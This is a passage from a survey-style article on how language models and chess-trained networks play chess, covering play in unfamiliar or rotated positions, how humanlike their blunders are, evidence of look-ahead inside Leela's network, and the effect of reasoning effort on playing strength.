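Every game eventually reaches a new position, and the models' play doesn't collapse there, so they can't be relying on recall alone. Carlini's completion model played at least a few thousand moves, many in positions that had never appeared online, without making an illegal one. A new position can still have many familiar features, such as a castled king behind its pawns. The models seem to play worse when such features are missing.

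*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) followed leading models of early 2026 through whole games, with 40 games between each pair. The models received the position code and the move record on every turn. They were about even in the opening, and the gaps between them grew in the middle of the game. Illegal and badly formatted moves were concentrated late in the games, especially for the weaker models.

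Unfamiliar positions could explain this, but late positions also differ in other ways. By then, a weaker model is usually losing and faces more threats to its king, and the move record is longer. All the models also favoured the Sicilian Defence as Black, so the researchers ran a second tournament with games starting from 20 different openings. The ranking stayed similar, but these were 20 of the most popular openings on Lichess, so the result shows only that the models did not depend on a single opening.

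### The same board with a different past

When a model plays worse in one set of positions than in another, that set may just be harder. Carlini avoided this problem in 2023 by keeping the position the same and changing the moves that led to it. He gave a model chess puzzles as complete move records. For each puzzle, he used a program to find a second sequence of legal moves that reached the same board by a route no sensible players would take. In one example, a player gives up the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, then gives away the knight too.

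The best move was the same in both versions, but the model was about half as good at finding it after the implausible moves. An engine would have done equally well in both, because its choice depends only on the current position and a few facts such as castling rights.

Carlini offered two explanations. The absurd moves may have made the game look like one between weak players, so the model predicted the kind of move a weak player would make next. Or they may have made the model's internal representation of the board inaccurate, much as masters following a blindfold game lose track of the position when the moves make no sense. The model would make mostly legal but poor moves under the first explanation, and more illegal moves under the second. Carlini counted both kinds of move as failures, so his result doesn't show which explanation is right.

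Karvonen's experiments on chess-only transformers support the first explanation. When games began with 20 random moves, shifting the larger network's internal activity towards strong play restored half of the score it had lost. The same change raised the smaller network's score from 15.7% to 31.3%, recovering a little less than half of its drop from 49.6%. Both networks could evidently play better in these games than they did.

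The other half of the loss could come from the network losing track of the board, but there are simpler possible explanations. Random moves sometimes leave a player in a hopeless position, and the push was a crude adjustment that may not have restored all of the network's skill. Karvonen's networks learned from games between players of all levels, so imitating weak players helped them predict moves. A general model that has seen mostly strong players' games may imitate weak players less.

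### Rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped boards

A second way to keep the difficulty constant is to change how a position looks without changing its value. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate such pairs of positions in centipawns, not to choose moves. A colour swap exchanges the two sides and turns the board around, so White's advantage becomes Black's and the evaluation should change sign. A left-right mirror image should keep the same value if nobody can castle. A 180-degree rotation should too if there are also no pawns, since pawns are the only pieces that move in one direction.

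Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if, after allowing for the change of sign, the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight. The table shows the share of consistent pairs for two of the changes. The last column gives the share of illegal positions that each model refused to evaluate.

| Model | Consistent after colour swap | Consistent after rotation | Illegal positions refused |
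|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 1.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 3.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 2.8% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 9.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 10.6% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 3.6% | 96.0% |

In one colour-swapped pair, Stockfish scored the original −447 and the copy +425, both from White's perspective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −450 for both, which was almost exactly right for the original but badly wrong for the copy. Among models with comparable figures for mirror images, the three most consistent were DeepSeek Chat, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Turbo, whose evaluations of the two positions agreed in 71% to 76% of pairs.

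Rotated positions were far harder for the models, whose error messages suggest that they misread the position code before making any chess judgment. They declared rotated positions illegal 1,324 times, although all of them were legal. In 818 of those answers, the models said that one side had two kings. A normal code starts with Black's back row and ends with White's, but after rotation the white king usually stood at Black's end of the board. The models answered as though pieces were on squares they did not occupy.

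The test exaggerates the effect somewhat, because Hu and colleagues made the positions by playing random moves and then deleting all the pawns, so even the originals were odd. But the models refused only 355 times on the originals, compared with 1,367 times on the rotated copies, so the odd positions alone can't account for the failure. Five of the six models answered without written reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned first and still failed on rotation.

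Lichess' *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* summarises the first version of this study. It reports that the boards were rotated by 90 degrees and that ChatGPT did worst, with its evaluations changing by about 25 pawns. The revised study tested only 180-degree rotations and warns against ranking the models this way. Its averages leave out pairs in which the model output a forced checkmate or no evaluation for at least one position. This usually happened with DeepSeek Chat, so its average covers only 32 pairs, compared with 366 for GPT-5.1, and made it look steadier than it was.

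Hu and colleagues also included positions that cannot occur, such as one with a white pawn on g1. White's pawns start on the second row and only move forward, so none can be on the first. The prompt listed pawns on the first row among the things to check for, but DeepSeek Chat still gave White a winning score of 10,000 centipawns. Grok 4.1 Fast gave +950, GPT-5.1 gave +250 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to evaluate the position and cited the pawn as the reason.

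Scoring an illegal position doesn't prove that a player is ignorant of the rules. Stockfish returned +511 for the same board because nobody programmed it to object. But the models had instructions to object, and four of them missed the pawn or failed to act on it. A high refusal rate doesn't prove understanding either, because a model that calls every odd position illegal would score 100%. This is a real problem, since models also refused legal rotated boards.

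### Networks whose training data is known

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own network for *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, so they knew exactly which kinds of position were new to it. The network learned from more than 500 million positions, each given as a position code with the move Stockfish preferred. Before training, they removed every position that a player could reach only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones.

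| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kind | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had never seen a third queen, yet it nearly always moved legally with extra pieces on the board. It must have learned how queens move in general. On the removed kind of puzzle, it made only four illegal moves in 1,000, all with a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. The rule against exposing one's own king seems to be the hardest for these networks to learn.

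Its choice of moves got worse by more, though not by as much as the last column suggests. A starting position has many reasonable first moves, so a good player will often choose a different one from Stockfish. In the shuffled starting positions, 89% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten. The boards with up to 15 knights have a similar problem, because White probably has many ways to win.

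Whole games give clearer evidence. In a tournament against five weak levels of Stockfish, the network fell from third place in standard chess to fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Its drop was much smaller on Lichess, where it played people and bots and rated higher than 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose some of their familiar patterns in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as well as before. This evidence is indirect because different people play the two variants, but it is a rare comparison of a network and human players in the same unfamiliar setting.

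The network played worst in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them rather than by checkmate. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but its rating was higher than that of only 8.4% of Lichess players.

These results show that a transformer can learn rules that carry over to strange boards. General models may do worse because chess is a small part of their training. However, the tests aren't equivalent. The models that Pleiss and colleagues tested had trouble mainly when they were in check, and the player to move is never in check in the shuffled starting positions or on the boards full of knights.

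Models trained on small datasets can rely much more on recall. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three copies of a small network on chess positions and tested them on new checkmate puzzles. One copy, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, made legal moves 98.5% of the time and found a correct move 82% of the time. Another, trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games, made legal moves only 28.3% of the time and found a correct move 2% of the time.

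Tang attributes the difference in how often the copies played legal moves to the kinds of position in training. But the second copy trained on about 240 times fewer positions and saw each one thousands of times, so it may have memorised them because there was little else to learn. Tang also argues that high puzzle scores come from matching patterns, since the best copy outscored a chess-trained language model more than a hundred times its size. That result shows that a player can solve puzzles without general ability, but not that it has failed to learn the rules. Scattered positions would be a good test of whether it has learned them.

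### How to separate recall, interpolation and use of the rules

The three ways of finding a move predict different results when the position changes but the difficulty does not.

| Test | Recall | Interpolation | Use of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new position from a normal game | Play collapses | Little change | Little change |
| A strange position with the same number of legal moves and the same checks | Play collapses | More illegal and poor moves | Legality holds; good moves may take longer |
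| A rotated or colour-swapped copy | The two answers are unrelated | Agreement depends on how familiar the copy looks | The answers match |
| A familiar board with one rule changed | The usual move, even if now illegal | Often the usual move | A move that fits the new rule |

Recall alone cannot explain how language models play chess, since they play whole games in new positions. Interpolation best explains the play of general models that answer with little written reasoning. Their play gets gradually worse as the board becomes less familiar, and they fail when it is rotated, although rotation changes nothing that matters to the game. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained comes closer to using the rules, at least for determining which moves are legal.

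Running the second test, which Pleiss and colleagues propose as future work, would strengthen the evidence for general models. They suggest comparing rare positions that could still arise in a game with common ones, matched for material and the number of legal moves. Matching for checks as well would remove the largest known difference between their sets of positions. They also propose giving the models a list of legal moves, which would show whether models still choose badly in unfamiliar positions when they can't break the rules.

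Adding a plain list of the pieces to the position code, as Wen and colleagues did, would help show whether the models misread unfamiliar positions or misjudge them. If the list restored legal play in scattered positions, we could conclude that the models know the rules but have trouble reading unusual codes. Researchers should also give human players the same positions, with and without the list, under a time limit. Without those results, we can't tell how much of the models' decline is a weakness of language models and how much comes from the ordinary difficulty of playing scattered positions.

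## Which human player do their blunders resemble?

The strongest models now make legal moves more than 99% of the time, so they must lose most of their games through bad legal moves. People do too, which lets us compare their blunders with the models'.

One idea about which people language models resemble predates Alexander's game against GPT-2. In February 2019, soon after OpenAI announced the model, the blogger Sarah Constantin published the essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She found that GPT-2's sample texts looked normal when she skimmed them and absurd when she read them carefully. In one, a species of unicorn is named after its distinctive horn but is then described as having four horns. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with readers "on autopilot".

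She also quoted Robin Hanson, a professor who thinks that much human talk relies on knowing which words tend to go together. Most of his students could write essays this way, but they got exam questions wrong when those word associations suggested an incorrect answer. Someone replying to the essay wrote that unfocused humans "are probably doing something very similar to a bot".

The essay doesn't discuss chess, but it suggests that a player on autopilot would play familiar openings fluently and follow plausible plans, but miss threats that a moment's attention would reveal. GPT-2's lost queen fits this description, as does a game that ChatGPT lost to Magnus Carlsen in July 2025. According to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Loses in a Game of Chess Against Magnus Carlsen*, ChatGPT lost all its pawns while Carlsen did not lose a piece. Carlsen told ChatGPT that it had played the opening really well but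 "failed to follow it up correctly".

However, a model that simply plays worse in unfamiliar positions would also start well and then play badly. An inattentive player, unlike a weak one, can see the threat when told to look. One could test for this by asking a model for the opponent's best reply right after it blunders. If it named the winning capture at once, it had knowledge it didn't use when choosing its move. If it couldn't, the blunder would look more like a novice's.

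### How often models choose the human move

Researchers usually measure how humanlike a model's play is by its match rate. They give the model positions from human games and count how often its most likely move is the one the person played.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used this measure to test whether a weakened engine plays like a weak person. It compared 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Limiting an engine's search depth therefore makes it weaker but doesn't make its mistakes resemble a person's.

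They then built Maia, a set of nine networks trained on human games from Lichess. Each network learned from players in a different 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900, and chose moves without search. Each was best at predicting the moves of players rated near its band. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that Maia matched up to 53% of human moves, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

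Later networks do better. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) built Allie by retraining a version of GPT-2 on 91 million fast games. Allie also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from Lichess. "GPT-3.5" here is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model that Carlini connected to Lichess.

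| Model | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5 is the only general language model in the table, and it predicted people's moves better than Maia did. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested it again on three sets of positions, with the players' ratings and the time limit in the prompt. GPT-3.5 matched between 55% and 57% of the human moves, about a percentage point behind Allie. A Leela network, which plays much better chess than GPT-3.5, matched only 41% to 43%. GPT-3.5 must therefore be doing more than choosing good moves that people also happen to choose.

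A high match rate is weak evidence about a model's blunders, though. If people blunder on 5% of their moves, a model that matches 60% of their other moves but none of their blunders has a match rate of 0.95 × 60% = 57%, about the same as Maia-3's. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, gives an example of the opposite problem, where a model makes blunders that people wouldn't. A model that gives the right move a probability of 95% and a weird blunder 5% would make two such blunders, on average, in a 40-move game. It would be easy to beat despite its excellent match rate.

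Researchers can avoid this problem by looking separately at the positions where people made mistakes. *Maia-2* (2024) did this for its chess-only network by sorting human moves by how much they reduced the chance of winning. The network predicted moves better than the original Maia networks across most of that range. No published study has done the same for a general language model, so we don't know how many of GPT-3.5's matches were shared mistakes.

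### Do errors rise in the same positions?

A model could also resemble people by finding the same positions difficult. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's moves with Leela's in positions where the two disagreed, looking for known human biases. Most of the biases it examined appeared in Maia's moves. But people tend to prefer advancing to retreating, and Maia, which learned only from human games, was no less willing than Leela to move backwards.

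The formula that Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan fitted to human endgames offers a sharper test. In it, c measures how strongly a player favours safe moves. Suppose two players both blunder 5% of the time when half the legal moves are blunders. The first follows the formula, which gives this rate when c = 19. The second normally plays perfectly but picks a legal move at random on one move in ten.

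| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Player who follows the human formula | Player with random lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% | 9% |

The two players are identical in moderately dangerous positions and very different in dangerous ones. Distracted people don't move at random, so the second player is an extreme case. Still, testing a language model on solved endgames would show whether it blunders mainly where people do, though nobody has published such a test.

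### Imitating a player who is short of time

People also blunder more when they are short of time. Maia and Maia-3 learned little about these blunders because their developers removed the moves played after a player first had less than 30 seconds left.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept those moves. They trained two versions of a network similar to Maia-3, one that received the time limit, the time left on both clocks and the time spent on recent moves, and one that received zeros instead. In their data, players' average loss rose from 60 centipawns with plenty of time to 136 when they had less than 5% of their starting time left.

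Dziwniel and Lu then compared blunder rates in positions where a person really had been that short of time. They also gave false times to the network that took the clock as an input, so that the player appeared to have plenty left.

| Player | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock times | 11.4% |
| Network without clock times | 9.5% |
| Network with false, comfortable clock times | 9.0% |

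The network given the real clock times blundered almost exactly as often as people did. Each version was trained only once, but the effect of the false times is hard to explain unless the network used the clock.

The network does the same amount of calculation for every move, whatever the clock shows. It blunders more on a low clock because the people in its training games did, so a model's errors can resemble a hurried player's even when the model isn't short of time. A hurried person needs more thinking time to play better, but this network improved when researchers changed a few numbers in its input.

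Two newer models also take the clock into account. Marcus developed Chessbook-1, a training opponent with 199 million parameters, and compared it with Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, which has 5.6 billion. On 28,000 positions from ordinary blitz games, all three matched about 57% of human moves. On 30,000 random positions from games at every speed, including the last seconds on the clock, Chessbook-1 was slightly ahead of Maia-3. Its lead was largest in very fast games and when players had almost no time left.

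Chessbook-1 makes more errors in time scrambles, as people do. On Marcus's 100-point scale for play in time scrambles, it scored 84, compared with 57 for Maia-3 and 99 for Allie 2.0. These scores are a developer's ratings of their own product and its rivals, although a rival scored highest.

Lichess's public game records include clock times, so a general language model may also have learned that players with little time make mistakes. No published study has varied the clock times in such a model's prompt and counted its blunders.

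### Predicting a move without trying to win

A bad move needn't be a lapse, as when Carlini's model copied the joke opening known as the Bongcloud. The prompt named Carlsen as Black, and he has played a game against Hikaru Nakamura in which both players brought out their kings this way. An engine that evaluates only the strength of the model's reply would still mark it as a mistake.

Carlini called the model the most human chess opponent he had played, because it plays the moves people play. In one game it reached a strong position and then sacrificed a rook for an attack that looked dangerous but didn't work, which is how club players lose many games.

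He also tested the model on several thousand Lichess puzzles and measured its success at ratings from 400 to 2400, counting a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move. He expected tactics to be its weakest area because it wasn't looking ahead. Yet it solved a puzzle rated 2600 by capturing on e5 with its queen, although a pawn defended that square. Recapturing with the pawn would have allowed checkmate on the back row. In another position, any player would have seen which pawn to push, but the model pushed a different one, to h5.

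We should expect anyone who tries thousands of puzzles to solve some very hard ones and fail some easy ones. Lichess bases a puzzle's rating roughly on how often people solve it, so we can treat each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. By the rating formula, a player rated 1800 solves about 1% of puzzles rated 2600 and fails about 1% of those rated 1000.

The success rate on easy puzzles would be better evidence of inattention than a few striking examples. The table compares a steady player rated 1800 with an equally skilled player who loses concentration and fails every tenth puzzle.

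| Puzzle rating | Steady player | Player with lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 99% | 89% |
| 1400 | 91% | 82% |
| 1800 | 50% | 45% |
| 2200 | 9% | 8% |

Lapses matter most on the easiest puzzles, because the player would have failed most of the hard ones anyway. A model whose success rate levelled off well below 100% on easy puzzles would look like an inattentive player. A novice would also do much worse on the hard puzzles.

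### How a model can outplay the people it imitates

A model trained on weak players' games can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess-only transformers on Lichess games with a limit on the players' ratings. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, but a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

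The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, T, which controls how strongly a program favours the most likely moves. A common method raises each move's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the program plays each move with the probability the model gives it. As T approaches zero, it plays the most likely move almost every time.

Suppose Black's queen is under attack. Each of three players saves it only 40% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake from the other two. A model trained on equal numbers of their games will predict the average of their move probabilities.

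| Player | Retreat the queen | Push a pawn | Attack a rook | Move the queen to a5 and lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Clara | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At T = 1, the model saves the queen 40% of the time, just like the players. At T = 0.5, the probability rises to

0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.16/0.28 = 57%

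All three players usually lose the queen, but at a temperature of 0.1 the model plays the retreat that saves it more than 99% of the time. The retreat is the only move the players have in common, so the effect is like a majority vote.

The vote fails if the players share a mistake. If Anna and Ben also moved the queen to a5 60% of the time, that move would be the most likely. At a low temperature the model would play it every time and do worse than any of them.

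In the games that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues analysed, lowering the temperature almost to zero raised the network's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits their suggestion that a weak player often plays reasonably until making one serious blunder, which a vote among many players can prevent.

The researchers think the network trained on players up to 1500 failed to improve because those players' choices varied less. In common positions, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. But the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that a network of this size may be unable to play much above 1500, whatever games it learns from.

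If the voting explanation is right, a language model that plays its most likely move should make few of the odd mistakes that individual novices make. Its remaining blunders should be tempting moves that many people would play in similar positions, like GPT-2's queen to a5. They would resemble the blunders of a strong player in a hurry. This is an inference, since nobody has sorted a general model's blunders into those that many players make and those peculiar to individuals.

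### The four human players compared

Of the four kinds of player described earlier, the hurried master and the distracted player make mistakes most like those of language models. Neither is a complete match, and the evidence for both comparisons is indirect.

| Player | What fits | What doesn't fit | Direct comparison of blunders with general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Simple threats missed; winning positions not won | Fluent openings; some hard puzzles solved | None published |
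| Hurried master | Plausible moves that fail to one reply | The model isn't short of time; it may blunder more often | None published; clock tests cover chess-only networks |
| Blindfold master | Bad moves based on a misread position | Tactical errors that remain when the board is correct | None published |
| Distracted player | Lapses amid otherwise good play | No evidence yet that the model could see the threat if asked | None published |

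The comparison with novices works best for weak models. Liu and colleagues found that these often drew winning positions because they failed to deliver checkmate. A master, even a distracted one, would usually win such games. But novices seldom play the opening well, and GPT-4's training text included move records only from players rated 1800 or higher, so it had few novices' games to imitate. Novices' moves are also harder to predict. In Marcus's random positions, all three models matched about 46% of the moves of players rated below 1000 and about 60% of the moves of players rated above 2400.

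The best evidence that models blunder like a hurried master comes from the tactics they miss. In 2025, Wen and colleagues found that short tactics were the hardest category in ChessQA, with an average score of 17.4%. Models sometimes reasoned soundly and still chose an inferior move. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) studied models that comment on chess positions. When the models could check the board and the legality of moves, most of their simpler factual errors disappeared. The remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as overlooking a defence or imagining a forced sequence that didn't exist. Commentators don't have to choose a move, but a player who made the same errors would be caught out by unexpected replies.

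Allie's games against people are evidence against this comparison. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had Allie play blitz on Lichess, where its opponents also had little time to think. Without search, it scored 11.1% against players rated above 2400, the score expected of a player rated about 360 points below them. It lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. With search, it matched players rated 2500. Imitating strong players' moves was therefore not enough to reproduce even their blitz play.

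A blindfold master's typical blunder comes from imagining a piece on a square it has left. Researchers could look for this kind of error in a model's games by moving one piece back to an earlier square and checking whether the blunder would then have been a good move. GPT-2's queen to a5 might pass this test. Wen and colleagues saw gains when they added a list of pieces, which shows that misreading the board causes some errors, but the tactical errors in *Hallucinations on the Board* suggest that it doesn't cause all of them.

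Constantin's comparison with a person who isn't concentrating remains plausible for models that answer immediately, but it lacks evidence that these models have the ability they fail to use. Karvonen's chess-only networks were capable of playing better after random openings than they did, but they were apparently imitating weak players, which isn't the same as failing to pay attention. A more direct test would be to ask a general model how it would reply to its own blunder, especially if people also played the same positions with and without a second task to distract them.

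## Do language models look ahead?

A model can look ahead by working out the consequences of a move inside the network, while it calculates what to play, or by writing them out as text before it answers. A reasoning model could do both. GPT-2 wrote nothing before it moved its queen to a5, so any look-ahead would have had to happen inside the network.

A language model could look ahead inside its network or in the text it writes before choosing a move. Researchers test for the first by reading and altering a network's internal activity, and for the second by checking what a model writes or changing how much it writes.

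### How strong a network can get without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer trained only on chess could play without an engine's search. They took ten million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained networks to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without trying out any replies.

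The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

The network earned this rating with some help from Stockfish's search. It had trouble finishing won games because it gave the same score to a checkmate in three moves and one in five, so it could switch between plans without completing either. When the network gave each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. This may be partly because people often resign lost games, while programs play on. A chess master who studied the network's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably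 than people do.

Some of this strength could come from recognising patterns. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another network that found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position where the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. Calculating a few more moves helps little in a fortress, because the stronger side still can't make progress. But a network could also have learned to look ahead within its layers. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers and kept the number of parameters fixed, a network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%. More layers allow more steps of calculation, though they could also help a network recognise more complicated patterns.

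### Finding a future move inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of future moves inside the network that Leela Chess Zero uses to suggest moves. They ran it without Leela's search, so it had to choose a move in one pass through its 15 layers. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for a future move in the numbers for the square where the piece would land.

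They used about 22,500 Lichess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To test whether the network used the rook's move when it chose the knight's move, they altered its activity:

1. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.
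2. They ran Leela on both versions and copied its numbers for one square, at one layer, from the changed version into the original.
3. They let the remaining layers finish and measured how much less likely the network was to choose the right move.

The square of the player's follow-up move, h4 in this example, was unusually important. At layer 10, replacing its numbers lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing the move divided by the probability of not choosing it. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the largest fall from replacing any other square's numbers was only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

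A probe identified the follow-up move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the strength of this connection to zero, a change to one of about 1.5 million such numbers, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

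Some parts of the network pass information along the paths of a particular kind of piece, such as a rook's rows and columns. In another experiment, Jenner and colleagues stopped these parts from passing on what the piece could do from its future square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, so the network was evidently using the consequences of the follow-up move. This makes it less likely that the network only recognised the knight sacrifice as part of a familiar combination and represented the rook's move without calculating anything.

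The researchers don't know how the network does this calculation, or whether it compares several lines. They chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied longer lines of play in the same network. Counting each side's moves separately, he found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could read the seventh only weakly. In positions with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had represented both. The opponent's replies mattered much less than the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues had also seen this, and thought the reason might be that the reply in a puzzle is usually obvious.

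### Seeing the right move and not playing it

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose a bad move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would have chosen after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Probes could still identify the follow-up move in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, and altering that move's square still affected the choice.

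In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers gave too much weight to safety. They adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, similar adjustments raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some puzzles it had solved before.

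The network had an ability that it failed to use, which is the kind of evidence missing from the comparison between language models and a distracted player. But the network behaved more like a cautious player who sees a sacrifice and doesn't trust it than like one who wasn't paying attention.

A network that misses a checkmate in one move may still have detected it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White's queen could give checkmate on h7. A newer Leela network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the preference for the capture to the network giving too much weight to defence around the pawn on g2.

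### Why a language model may be different

Jenner and colleagues caution against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their results. Leela's network differs from a language model in several ways. It receives the board directly, while a language model has to work out the position from text. It also learned to predict the moves that a search program favored, so its training rewarded finding the results of a search. A language model learns to predict what people write, and a game between weak players can be easier to predict without looking ahead. Finally, Leela's network only plays chess.

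Karvonen's networks were closer to language models because they learned from move records, but he probed them for the current board and the players' skill, not for future moves. Evidence that language models look ahead in ordinary text is limited. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a probe on GPT-2 could predict text four tokens ahead, but only from some layers. Four tokens may cover only a move or two of chess. A later comparison found little sign of information about future text in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

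Look-ahead can appear in networks that were not built for chess. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator retrained to draw its next move on a chessboard. Probes on its activity predicted the opponent's reply and the move after it better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move. The extra information must have come from the network, although a probe alone can't show that the network used it to choose the move. The generator was also retrained on chess puzzles, whereas a general language model sees chess only occasionally.

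### The same model with more time to write

Reasoning-effort settings make written look-ahead easier to study because researchers can change how much a model writes without changing the model. In LLM CHESS, Kolasani and colleagues found that o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, blundered on 31.3%. Against an opponent that played random moves, o3's games averaged 64 moves at low effort and 40 at medium effort, counting each side's moves separately. At low effort, o3 won only 27 of its 30 games.

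Several short attempts at a move were not clearly better than one longer attempt. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort each propose a move, and then one copy at medium effort chose among them. With three proposals, this setup did slightly better than o4-mini at medium effort alone, and with five it did slightly worse.

The Lichess-based leaderboard rates several models at more than one level of effort.

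| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1866 | 1755 |
| GPT-5 | 201 | not rated | 1085 | not rated |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not rated | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not rated | 1758 | 2025 | 2124 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not rated | 2150 | 2243 | 2101 |

Models often gain hundreds of rating points when they go from little or no written reasoning to a moderate amount. Most of the samples are too small to show whether reasoning beyond that makes a difference. Gemini 4 Argon is rated 99 points higher at high effort than at medium, but it played only 6 games at high effort and 36 at medium, so the margin of error on the difference is about 300 points. Gemini 4 Carbon has played only one game at high effort.

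Some of the improvement comes from making fewer illegal moves rather than choosing better legal ones. Gemini 3 Flash's first attempt at a move was legal 92.4% of the time with minimal effort and 97.9% with medium effort. If illegal moves occur independently, it would forfeit about 82% of 40-move games with minimal effort and 20% with medium effort. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case of better play, because about 99% of its moves were legal at both low and high effort, yet its rating was 362 points higher at high effort, with a margin of error of about 255.

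### Does reasoning help less in unfamiliar positions?

Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal and moderate effort on their familiar, random-move and scattered positions. The table shows its average loss in centipawns, with illegal moves counted as 1,000. The results are for standard notation, so they differ a little from the earlier figures for GPT-5. Some are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

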